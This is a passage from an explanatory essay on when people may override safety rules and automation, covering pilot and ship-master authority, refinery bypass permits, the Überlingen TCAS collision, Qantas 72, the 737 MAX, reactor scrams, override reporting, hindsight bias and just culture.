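Pilots have much wider discretion. Under the US rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91, the general operating rules, as far as needed to meet the emergency. One of those rules requires pilots to follow the limits in the aircraft's flight manual, so the pilot may exceed those limits too. Nobody has to approve the decision, and the pilot sends the Federal Aviation Administration a written report only if it asks for one.

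An airliner that catches fire soon after take-off may be above its maximum landing weight because most of its fuel is still on board. Getting rid of fuel takes time, so the pilot may choose to land immediately. US certification rules require the aircraft's structure to withstand landing at a descent rate of 10 feet per second at the design landing weight, and 6 feet per second at the design take-off weight. A gentle touchdown should therefore be survivable, and mechanics can check for damage afterwards.

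Under 91.3, a pilot may deviate from the rules only as far as needed to handle the emergency, though 91.3 doesn't require the pilot to look for a compliant alternative first. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals against penalties, has rejected the emergency defense when a pilot's own poor planning caused the emergency.

SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, forbids the owner, the charterer or anyone else to prevent a ship's master from making a decision that, in the master's professional judgment, is necessary for safety of life or protection of the marine environment. This applies even when there is no emergency. The ISM Code, which SOLAS makes compulsory for most large commercial ships, requires the company's safety system to state that the master has overriding authority on safety and pollution.

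Suppose a charterer wants cargo delivered by Friday and a storm lies across the route. The master may slow down or go around it, even if the ship arrives on Sunday. But this authority is mainly a defense against commercial pressure, and it doesn't cancel every rule that governments impose on ships. The international collision rules have their own, narrower exception, under which a ship may depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

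| Who may act | When | What they may depart from | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor licensee | Emergency, with people needing immediate protection and no adequate compliant step apparent | License conditions and technical specifications | Senior operator or a superior |
| US pilot in command | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Any Part 91 rule, as far as necessary | None |
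| Ship's master | Whenever the master judges it necessary for safety or the marine environment | Instructions from the owner, charterer or others | None |

The simplest explanation for the difference is that pilots and masters may have nobody to ask. A ship can be days from port, and an airliner with a fire on board may have only minutes to land, while a reactor always has a second qualified person nearby. Pilots and masters also share the danger with everyone on board, so they have a strong reason to be careful, whereas a reactor crew's mistake could affect a whole region.

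Because pilots have wider discretion, one who misreads the situation can act on the mistake without anyone else's agreement. Airlines reduce this risk by training the other pilot to speak up, but the captain can overrule them. A reactor operator can't lawfully depart from the license without approval from the senior operator or someone more senior.

### How to switch off a protection safely

A planned bypass allows time for more careful preparation. In chemical plants and refineries, much of the detail on how to prepare comes from IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems. US plants with large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals must also follow the process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rule's paragraph on managing change, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), covers changes to equipment and procedures other than like-for-like replacements,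 though it doesn't specifically mention bypasses.

Suppose a refinery pumps liquid butane into a pressurized tank, and an automatic trip stops the pump if the level gets too high. The level sensor has become unreliable, and replacing it will take four hours. The safest choice would be to stop filling the tank during the repair. To keep filling, the refinery would need to bypass the trip.

Staff first write down the reason for the bypass. OSHA requires them to consider the technical basis for a change before making it. A faulty sensor is a reason to repair the trip, but staff should also explain why the tank can't stand idle for four hours. Many proposed bypasses should probably be dropped at this step.

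Next, they assess the risk. OSHA requires them to consider the effect on safety and health, and IEC 61511 requires a hazard analysis before the plant runs with a safety device bypassed. Suppose the level gets high enough to need the trip once every ten years on average, and the trip fails one time in 100. The tank then overfills once every 1,000 years on average. With the trip switched off, every high level causes an overfill, so the tank overfills once every ten years. The chance of an overfill during four hours with the trip off is about 1 in 22,000.

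IEC 61511 still requires other measures that reduce the risk enough while the device is bypassed, even though that risk may look acceptable. The refinery could assign someone to watch a second level gauge and stop the pump by hand. If that person fails one time in ten, the chance of an overfill falls to about 1 in 220,000. The second gauge must not use the faulty sensor, and the person watching it shouldn't have other jobs at the same time.

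Both IEC 61511 and the OSHA rule then call for someone to authorize the bypass, but they leave the choice of person to the site. The approver should understand the hazard and not be under pressure to fill the tank on schedule. Under the OSHA rule, the company must also inform and train the workers whose tasks the change will affect before the changed part of the process starts up.

The approval needs a time limit, because risk accumulates for as long as the trip is off. If everyone forgets the bypass and the person watching the gauge goes home, the chance of an overfill over 30 days is about 1 in 120, eight times the normal risk for a year. When the limit expires, the crew should stop filling the tank or reassess the risk and ask for a new approval.

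IEC 61511 also requires a log of bypasses and some indication to the operators that a bypass is active. These are especially useful at a shift change, when the people who arranged the bypass leave. Without them, an incoming operator could reasonably assume that the trip would stop the pump.

After replacing the sensor, the crew removes the bypass and tests the trip, because someone may have wired the sensor wrongly or left the bypass switch on. It helps if a second person checks. Guidance attached to the OSHA rule warns that temporary changes tend to become permanent if they aren't controlled, and tells employers to use their change procedures to make sure equipment returns to its original condition.

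### When bypassing becomes routine

The main objection to bypass permits is that they make bypassing seem normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process, which she called the normalization of deviance. NASA and its contractor had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters on earlier flights, and each safe return made them more willing to accept it.

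The butane tank shows how this could happen with a protection. Suppose the new sensor is also unreliable, so the refinery bypasses the trip for four hours every week. If nobody watches the second gauge during a bypass, each one carries a risk of only about 1 in 22,000, and the manager who signs the permit sees nothing go wrong. But a year of these bypasses carries a risk of about 1 in 420, more than twice the tank's normal risk. Having someone watch the gauge should reduce that a great deal, but after 50 uneventful weeks that person may not be watching closely, and the manager may be signing permits without reading them.

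But a ban would not stop people from bypassing protections. A crew with an unreliable trip and a production target might put a wire across its contacts and tell nobody, as workers did in some of the cases that ended in prosecution. A secret bypass has no substitute protection or time limit, and the next shift doesn't know about it. Permits at least leave a record, and someone who adds up the entries can see that one trip has been off for 208 hours in a year.

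This reply is convincing only if the plant acts on the record. A permit system that approves the same bypass every week makes a bad practice look controlled. One remedy is to send repeat requests to a more senior manager, who must either pay for a permanent repair or explain in writing why the plant should keep running without one. Another is to install three sensors and have the trip act when any two show a high level. Technicians can then repair one sensor while the other two keep the trip working, which removes the need for the weekly bypass.

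## When does the machine's command outrank the person's?

In a few systems, a machine's command has priority over a trained person's judgment. Sometimes only a rule sets this priority, so a pilot could physically disobey the command but must not. In other cases, engineers build the priority into the controls, which then override the pilot's input.

### Collision-avoidance commands

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart. If they fail, an onboard device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), commands the crew to climb or descend. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of a 2002 collision, TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, height and closing speed. It then calculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest.

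Above 20,000 feet, TCAS gives a warning 48 seconds before the projected closest approach. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not maneuver yet. At 35 seconds, if the vertical gap still looks too small, TCAS issues a command. The pilot should respond within five seconds, climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, without asking the controller first.

If two aircraft at the same height descend at the same rate, they will stay at the same height, so their collision-avoidance units (TCAS) coordinate by radio to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. If both units pick the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses makes one of them switch. This works only if both crews obey, or if a crew that doesn't obey at least keeps out of the other's way.

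### The collision over Überlingen

Late on July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations about ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert, and the main telephone system had been down for part of the night.

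The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757 was about 50 feet lower, so neither aircraft would have had to pass through the other's altitude. The 757's DHL crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending.

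The DHL crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and did not take in the report. The collision, at 34,890 feet, destroyed both aircraft and killed all 71 people on board.

According to the FAA account, both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while DHL's procedures gave TCAS priority. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have separated if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS.

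TCAS can reverse a command that isn't working, but only under conditions, listed by the BFU, that are meant to keep it from reversing commands too often. The new direction must be predicted to give more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft must already be over 100 feet apart in the new direction. At least nine seconds must have passed since the first command, and at least four must remain. The two aircraft stayed at nearly the same height as they descended toward each other, so they never met all these conditions. A later version of TCAS improved the reversal logic for this situation.

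A near-collision in January 2001 had given warning of the danger before Überlingen. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The crew obeyed the controller and ignored a TCAS command to climb, while a nearby DC-10 followed its own TCAS command to descend. The pilots could see each other and swerved in time, but the maneuver seriously injured nine people on the 747. Japan sent its recommendations to the international aviation authority a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

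### The present rule, and how often pilots follow it

Pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, according to IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*. They must then notify the controller of any deviation from the clearance. OPSGROUP, an organization for flight crews and dispatchers, says the exception is when the aircraft faces a more dangerous threat, such as terrain or a stall. TCAS stops issuing descend commands close to the ground.

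The rule does not excuse a pilot who thinks the command is unnecessary. Before it was settled, some specialists allowed more discretion. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, wrote that pilots may disregard a command when they are certain it is wrong. But the BFU thought a pilot had no better basis for the decision than TCAS. The BFU's position is safer, because a pilot who sees an aircraft through the window may be looking at the wrong one, and can't see what its crew has been told to do.

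Pilots often don't comply. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, assessed pilots' responses over nine million flight hours and found that they followed only 38 percent of commands. In 58 percent of cases, they did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, puts the share that flew in the opposite direction at 34 percent.

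In many of these failures, pilots may have been slow to respond rather than defiant. Compliance improved markedly 12 seconds after the command, though pilots still flew almost a third of the commands incorrectly. For plain "climb" and "descend" commands, FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30 percent, however long the command lasted. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, and up to 22 percent went the wrong way.

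SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the study did not examine why pilots did not comply. Radar data can't show whether a pilot misheard the advisory or trusted the controller instead. Most of these aircraft would probably have missed each other anyway, so pilots who respond slowly rarely learn that the delay matters.

Some crews receive no command because their TCAS is out of service or set to give warnings only. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found such aircraft flying over the core of Europe every day. One remedy for poor responses is to let the autopilot fly the maneuver, as an Airbus function does on suitably equipped aircraft. This should make responses faster and more consistent, but it gives the crew less time to notice a bad command before the autopilot starts to follow it.

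### Hard and soft flight limits

On Airbus fly-by-wire airliners, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and normally keep the aircraft within hard limits. However far the pilot moves the stick, the aircraft won't bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity, or raise its nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift.

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners have soft limits. On a 777, the control wheel starts to push back at a bank of about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further.

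Hard limits are most useful in a sudden emergency. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without having to judge how near it is to a stall. With soft limits, the pilot has to make that judgment while frightened and short of time.

Supporters of soft limits argue that designers may not have foreseen what the pilot needs. They often cite a China Airlines 747 that rolled out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at around five times the force of gravity, twice what the aircraft was designed for, and landed it with a damaged tail. A hard limit might have prevented that recovery, but it might also have prevented the roll that started the dive, which weakens the incident as evidence for soft limits.

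Serious accidents on both makers' modern aircraft are too rare, and have too many other causes, to show which approach is safer. Both approaches depend on the computers having correct data. An Airbus crew can remove a hard limit by switching off the units that supply its data, as a Lufthansa crew did in 2014, but they first have to work out that the limit is causing the problem.

### Qantas Flight 72

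On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose dropped sharply. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It lost nearly 700 feet before the crew recovered from the dive. Less than three minutes later, it dived again, losing about 400 feet.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to one of three units that supplied flight data. The unit was sending brief, falsely high readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. These readings indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, so the computers pushed the nose down.

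The designers had expected occasional spikes, so when a reading jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers treated it as valid. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s.

At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling. The captain had made the correct stick input, but the protection overrode it for a few critical seconds. After the second dive, the flight controls switched to a backup mode without that protection. The crew could not be sure the dives were over, so they diverted to the nearest suitable airport. Airbus later changed the software and gave crews a procedure for isolating a faulty unit.

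### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because its larger engines made the nose too easy to raise in some steep maneuvers. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It used only one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the airflow.

On October 29, 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the switch on his control wheel to bring it back up, and after a five-second pause MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

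On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down, but Boeing made MCAS bypass this feature. The pilots of Flight 610 could still have cut power to the stabilizer motor with two switches. A different crew had done that on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the captain of Flight 610 was dealing with several false warnings at once.

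The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew more, because Boeing and the FAA had told pilots about the switches after the first crash. When a sensor failed on March 10, 2019, the crew cut power to the stabilizer motor, but then had to move the stabilizer by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

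*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) cites the 737 MAX as a reason people must always be able to take full control. It argues that users are responsible for what the system does, even when the automation is in control. This is a good objection to the original MCAS, because the switches let the Ethiopian crew stop the software but gave them no practical way to undo what it had already done.

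People who can override a machine should not always be free to do so. The Tupolev crew had full control of their aircraft and used it to disobey a correct command. Pilots can have a physical means of overriding a machine while the rules limit its use to exceptional circumstances.

The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and doesn't act if they disagree too much. It normally acts only once per event, and the pilots can always counter it with the control column alone.

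### Why a reactor scram has to finish

At US reactors, a machine's action can also take priority temporarily. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the NRC has made part of its regulations, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, whether the automatic system or an operator started it. The operator must then take a deliberate step to return the system to normal.

Without a rule that a reactor trip must finish once it starts, a reactor could trip because of high pressure and then cancel the trip when the pressure dipped, leaving the control rods partly inserted. An operator might also cancel it after seeing one reassuring gauge. In a typical General Electric boiling-water reactor, a timer prevents the crew from resetting a trip for ten seconds, which gives the rods time to go all the way in.

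Barring operators from interrupting a reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, is much easier to defend than a hard flight limit. A needless scram does little harm while the cooling works, and the operators lose no other authority. An aircraft that lowers its nose by mistake has no safe state comparable to a reactor that is shut down and cooled.

The rule is harder to apply to emergency cooling, where "complete" could mean many hours of pumping. An operator may have good reason to reduce the flow before then, but operators at Three Mile Island reduced it wrongly because they misread how much water the reactor held. IEEE 603 allows deliberate intervention, so training and procedures have to make sure the operator has a sound reason to intervene.

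### Should a computer reject the take-off?

Many engineers and psychologists hold that a person should always have final authority over automation. Inagaki tested this principle on an engine failure during take-off. The crew should stop if the aircraft is below the decision speed, V1, and continue if it is above. They may have only a second or two to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to act.

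Inagaki's mathematical model assumes that the sensor sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may misjudge the situation or hesitate, partly because a burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances. Inagaki then compared the expected losses after an alert with the pilot in charge and with the computer in charge.

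A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose a fraction f of alerts are false, and a needless stop costs c. A computer that stops at every alert loses fc on average. A pilot recognizes a share s of the false alerts and correctly carries on, but hesitates with probability h, which adds a loss D. The pilot's average loss is f(1 − s)c + hD. The pilot should therefore decide when:

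hD < fsc

Suppose 10 percent of alerts are false, and the pilot recognizes 80 percent of those but hesitates 5 percent of the time. The pilot should then decide as long as D, the harm from hesitating, is less than 1.6 times c, the harm from obeying a false alert. At low speed, a second's delay uses up little runway, so D is small. Close to V1, the same delay could send the aircraft off the end of the runway, and D may be many times larger than c.

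Inagaki's full model gave the same general pattern. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation.

Inagaki also argued that for the pilot to keep authority throughout, the cockpit would have to display "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", because an engine failure calls for aborting the takeoff before V1 and continuing it after. In an experiment, however, he and two colleagues found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between the pilot and the computer did.

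Airlines still leave the decision to abort a takeoff to the captain, but they let automation influence it by withholding some alarms. On some aircraft, the fire bell stays silent from V1, the last speed at which the crew can safely begin to stop, until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed. The delay is meant to avoid startling the crew into a dangerous stop.

### Automation that is wrong, strong and silent

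Inagaki's calculation can easily hide a problem that Sidney Dekker and David Woods discuss in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). Some automation can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. It does what would be right in the situation it has calculated, with enough power to cause harm and without making clear what it is doing. Their main example is the two 737 MAX crashes.

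MCAS fits the description well, although it was not strictly "silent". The stabilizer wheels spun noisily beside the pilots' knees each time it acted, but nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause.

The rate of false alerts in Inagaki's approach may be an average over thousands of flights, but on an aircraft with a damaged sensor, nearly every alert could be false. In the simplified example, raising f from 10 to 100 percent means that the pilot should decide until D reaches 16 times c, instead of 1.6 times c. A computer that relied on the average would therefore take over much too early on that aircraft.

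Adding more sensors does not fully solve the problem. Qantas 72 had three data units, but the software still acted on false readings from one. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarizes a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation accidents and incidents, which found that automated systems could overrule crews' attempts to recover, and that complicated connections between systems could turn planned backups into a single point of failure.

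These cases can't show how often strong automation does more harm than good, because the researchers chose flights on which something had gone wrong. Flights that a hard limit saved from a stall rarely get a detailed investigation. Dekker and Woods argue convincingly that a machine's assessment of its situation should be checked, but not that people should always have final authority. Inagaki is right that someone with one second to act may not have time to use that authority. He also acknowledges that computers fail and that having to monitor one constantly would add to a crew's work.

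### When machine priority is defensible

The first condition for letting a machine overrule a person is that waiting for the person would be worse than acting on the machine's reading. This is plausible 35 seconds before a possible collision, or when a pilot can't act. Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn, and some US combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot of approaching ground and pulls up if the pilot doesn't respond. A company that wants software to overrule its staff on a decision with an hour to spare would need a much better argument than speed.

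The machine also needs a reliable way to detect when its data are bad. Engineers should test this with frozen sensors, brief spikes and two sensors that fail together. When the readings disagree, the machine should usually hand back control with a clear explanation if the person has time to take over. If there isn't time, as in a reactor, it should move toward a safe state.

How much power the machine deserves depends on what happens when it is wrong:

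| Machine action | Likely harm if it is mistaken | How people can stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS command | Usually a few hundred feet off the assigned height | Refuse it, but only for a greater danger |
| Hard flight limit | A sudden dive, as on Qantas 72 | Switch off the units that feed it |
| Original MCAS | Loss of the aircraft | Cut the motor's power and turn a wheel by hand |
| Reactor scram | Lost electricity and some wear | Reset it once the rods are in |
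| Automatic rejection of a take-off | A needless high-speed stop | Very little, once the aircraft has slowed |

A machine that can act repeatedly needs a limit on its total effect, not just on each action. The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time it acted, about half of the nose-down travel, with no limit on the total. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that the pilots would soon counter the movement. Operators also need to practice the override under realistic conditions, because a switch that works in a calm simulator may be of little use at high speed with several alarms sounding.

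When several people or machines have to coordinate, they all need the same order of priority. An airline could not sensibly decide for itself that controllers outrank TCAS, even if its own pilots and controllers were excellent, because the other aircraft may belong to an airline that has decided the opposite. The low compliance figures suggest that a common rule is not enough, and that regulators and airlines also have to check that crews follow it.

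## How is an override recorded and reviewed?

Radar data can show that a pilot disobeyed a TCAS command, but not why. Many override records also capture what the operator did better than what the operator knew, although the rules usually judge an override by what was reasonable at the time.

### From the control room to the regulator

The reactor crew that opened an airlock door to free a technician relied on 50.54(x), the emergency exception to a plant's license. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires a plant to notify the NRC of such a deviation from its technical specifications as soon as practical, and always within one hour. If the crew has also declared an emergency, the call reporting it can cover the deviation too. The one-hour clause mentions only technical specifications, so a plant that departs from another license condition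 may have to report it under a different rule.

A plant must report a scram of a running reactor to the NRC within four hours, unless the scram was part of a planned test or operation. This applies even if a faulty relay caused the scram, so the NRC hears about needless stops. A crew's decision not to scram isn't reportable in itself. The NRC will hear of it only if it leads to something else that is, such as serious damage to a safety barrier. Counting these reports will therefore reveal needless stops much more easily than missed ones.

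The shift manager is usually responsible for the call to the NRC. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual Chapter 4.14 Reportability*, a 2013 training text, crews generally report an event when they are unsure whether they have to, and the plant can retract the report after a review. The NRC officer who answers mainly wants to know how serious the event is, what condition the plant is in and what might happen next. Those questions are right for an emergency, but the answers don't show which other options the crew considered.

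One part of the rule does help to preserve the crew's view by requiring the plant, while the event continues, to immediately report any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". What a crew says it doesn't understand at the time is better evidence of its confusion than what it remembers two months later. However, the manual says the NRC keeps its recordings of these calls for only a month.

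The plant then has 60 days to send a written licensee event report. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* lists this report alongside the one-hour call for any 50.54(x) deviation. If the plant uses the full 60 days, the recording may be gone before anyone can compare it with the report. The NRC should keep recordings of emergency departures until it has finished reviewing them.

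The written report must describe the event clearly and give its causes and the company's corrective actions. If human performance was a root cause, the report must also discuss the circumstances. But the rule doesn't expressly require it to state what the crew knew at each point or which compliant steps they rejected, even though a departure is lawful only if no adequate compliant step was immediately apparent. The company also writes the report after it knows how the event ended.

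Technical experts at NRC headquarters review these reports and arrange inspections with the regional offices. Inspectors can check the company's account against control-room logs and plant-computer data, and can interview the crew. The NRC has usually rated violations partly by how much they increased the risk of core damage, so a serious lapse can count even if no damage resulted. Penalties range from a minor finding that the company corrects to a fine or action against an operator's license, though a crew that made a reasonable emergency departure should face no penalty.

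These arrangements may soon change. The one-hour and four-hour deadlines were in force in July 2026, but gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported in September that the NRC wanted to update its rules on reporting nonemergency events and reduce routine recordkeeping. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed the proposal for May and the final rule for November 23. The proposal was late, so the final rule probably will be too. The NRC has also revised its inspection program, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned in a letter whether the agency had assessed the combined effect of so many changes.

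### Pilots' reports, recorders and restart notes

Private pilots report an emergency deviation only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks, but 14 CFR 121.557 requires airline captains to report any deviation in writing. They must send the report to the FAA through the airline's operations manager within 10 days of returning to their home base. During the emergency, they must also keep air traffic control and the airline's dispatchers informed.

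A captain's report has an advantage over the reactor company's because the person who made the decision explains it. But the captain may misremember and has an interest in making the decision look good.

Reviewers can check that account against automatic recordings. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps 25 hours of measurements, including control movements, speed and altitude. The cockpit voice recorder can also show what the crew noticed. At Überlingen, it captured the copilot's remark about the TCAS command, so investigators knew the Tupolev crew had heard the command. Without the recording, a reviewer might have assumed the crew missed it.

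Many US cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the recorder in time and it recorded over the conversation from the flight. This limit is a particular problem for reviewing successful overrides, because the recorder may keep running after a safe landing. Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders later that year.

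US locomotive recorders keep 48 hours of data, such as speed, throttle position and braking. Newer ones also record whether the engineer or an onboard computer applied the emergency brakes and which mandatory instructions appeared on the engineer's screen, but they can't show whether the engineer read those instructions.

Offshore rules require much less record-keeping. The eCFR text requires a written decision to resume work after a stop, but no clause requires a record of the stop itself. A company must document that it trained its workers to stop work, and keep those training records for two years. An auditor can therefore check more easily whether workers were trained than whether any of them has stopped work. The company must investigate a near miss only if facility managers or the offshore regulator decide that it could have had serious consequences.

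| Record | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor's telephone report | The plant's condition, and sometimes the crew's confusion | Options the crew rejected |
| Reactor's written report | Sequence, causes and corrective actions | The crew's view before the outcome |
| Airline captain's report | The captain's reasons | Details the captain forgot or left out |
| Aircraft recorders | Control movements, measurements and speech | Unspoken reasons, and older speech |
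| Locomotive recorder | Speed, controls and, on newer ones, displayed commands | Whether the engineer noticed them |
| Offshore decision to resume | That someone allowed work to restart | Who stopped it, and what they saw |

A short note would fill many of these gaps. Soon after an override, and before discussing it with colleagues, the operator could write down what they saw, what they thought was happening and what else they considered. The note should wait until the system is safe, and the operator will need to trust that it won't be used mainly to punish them.

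### How the outcome distorts a review

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57 percent. Telling a separate group that the Gurkhas had won raised the average for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent. In a second experiment, people who tried to answer as if they didn't know the result still showed the bias.

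Outcome bias affects how reviewers judge the decision itself. In a study published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to +3. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with heart disease, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the surgeon had the same information both times.

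Twenty students' responses to invented cases are weak evidence about professional investigators, but experts show the same tendency. In 1991, Robert Caplan and two colleagues published a study in which 112 anesthesiologists reviewed accounts of patients injured during treatment. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, one with a temporary injury and one with a permanent one. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

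Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in judgments of negligence. In their 1995 experiment, 24 percent of people deciding in advance thought the risk of a flood justified a city paying for a precaution. Among people told that a flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A warning about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

Both biases are likely to make reviewers too harsh on a crew that kept the system running before an accident. They also make reviewers too lenient on crews that were lucky. Suppose 500 operators each leave a protection off overnight, and each bypass has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an accident. On average, one accident will follow. If the company reviews only accidents, it will punish one operator and learn nothing about the other 499 who took the same risk.

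### A fairer way to judge

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome doesn't work well, so it is better to hide the outcome from some of them. In the airlock case, an investigator could list what the control room knew when it decided to open the door, including the technician's condition, the repair estimates and the state of the reactor. Senior operators from another plant could read the list and say what they would have done, before learning how the event ended.

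The psychologist James Reason recommended a similar "substitution test", which asks whether a comparable person might have acted the same way. If most other operators would have opened the door, it would be hard to call the crew unreasonable. The test doesn't prove they were right, because a whole profession can share a bad habit. In that case, retraining everyone makes more sense than punishing one crew.

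Reviewers should also write down the case for the alternatives. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias when they had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct. A reviewer could explain why waiting for the airlock repair might have seemed sensible and why it might have seemed dangerous.

Even a fair reconstruction has limits, because investigators can read a gauge's recorded value at their own pace, while the crew may have had a few seconds to look at it among dozens of others. The review therefore needs to establish what the crew could realistically have noticed, not just what information was in the control room.

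### Where just culture draws the line

Operators are unlikely to admit what they misunderstood if they will lose their jobs for it. A "just culture" protects people who make honest mistakes but still holds them responsible for reckless acts. European Union law on aviation reporting defines it as a culture that does not punish people for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts.

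Denmark's experience suggests that people are much more willing to report when they are protected. After a 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of penalties, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Carelessness almost certainly doesn't explain an increase that large. The new system may have brought in more reports of minor events, but those are useful too.

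A common version of just culture, associated with David Marx, separates three kinds of conduct. In a refinery, an operator who means to bypass one sensor but turns the wrong switch has made an error, and the company should support the operator and improve the labels. An operator who leaves a trip bypassed past its time limit because everyone on the shift does has drifted into taking a risk without appreciating it. The usual response is to coach the operator and remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive. An operator who knows that a tank is close to overflowing and wires around its trip to meet a target is being reckless, and discipline is appropriate.

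Emergency departures don't fit neatly into this scheme, because the operator breaks a limit on purpose. A manager who treats every deliberate breach as a violation would punish the airlock crew for using an exception the law provides. Reviewers have to decide whether the operator took an unjustifiable risk, so they have to consider what the departure was meant to prevent.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objects that the line between error and recklessness doesn't exist until someone draws it. A prosecutor and a fellow pilot may read the same act differently, and a manager may call an operator reckless to avoid questions about staffing. Dekker thinks who gets to draw the line matters more than exactly where it goes.

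Companies still need to draw a line, though that objection is a good reason not to let an operator's direct manager decide alone. Somebody will have to decide whether the man who wired around the trip can go back to the control room. Courts draw similar lines in negligence cases, partly by publishing their standards, hearing both sides and allowing appeals. A company can do much the same, with a panel that includes experienced operators and excludes anyone who was responsible for the production target. The panel will still make some wrong decisions, but fewer than a manager who improvises after an accident.

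### The driver in the frozen truck

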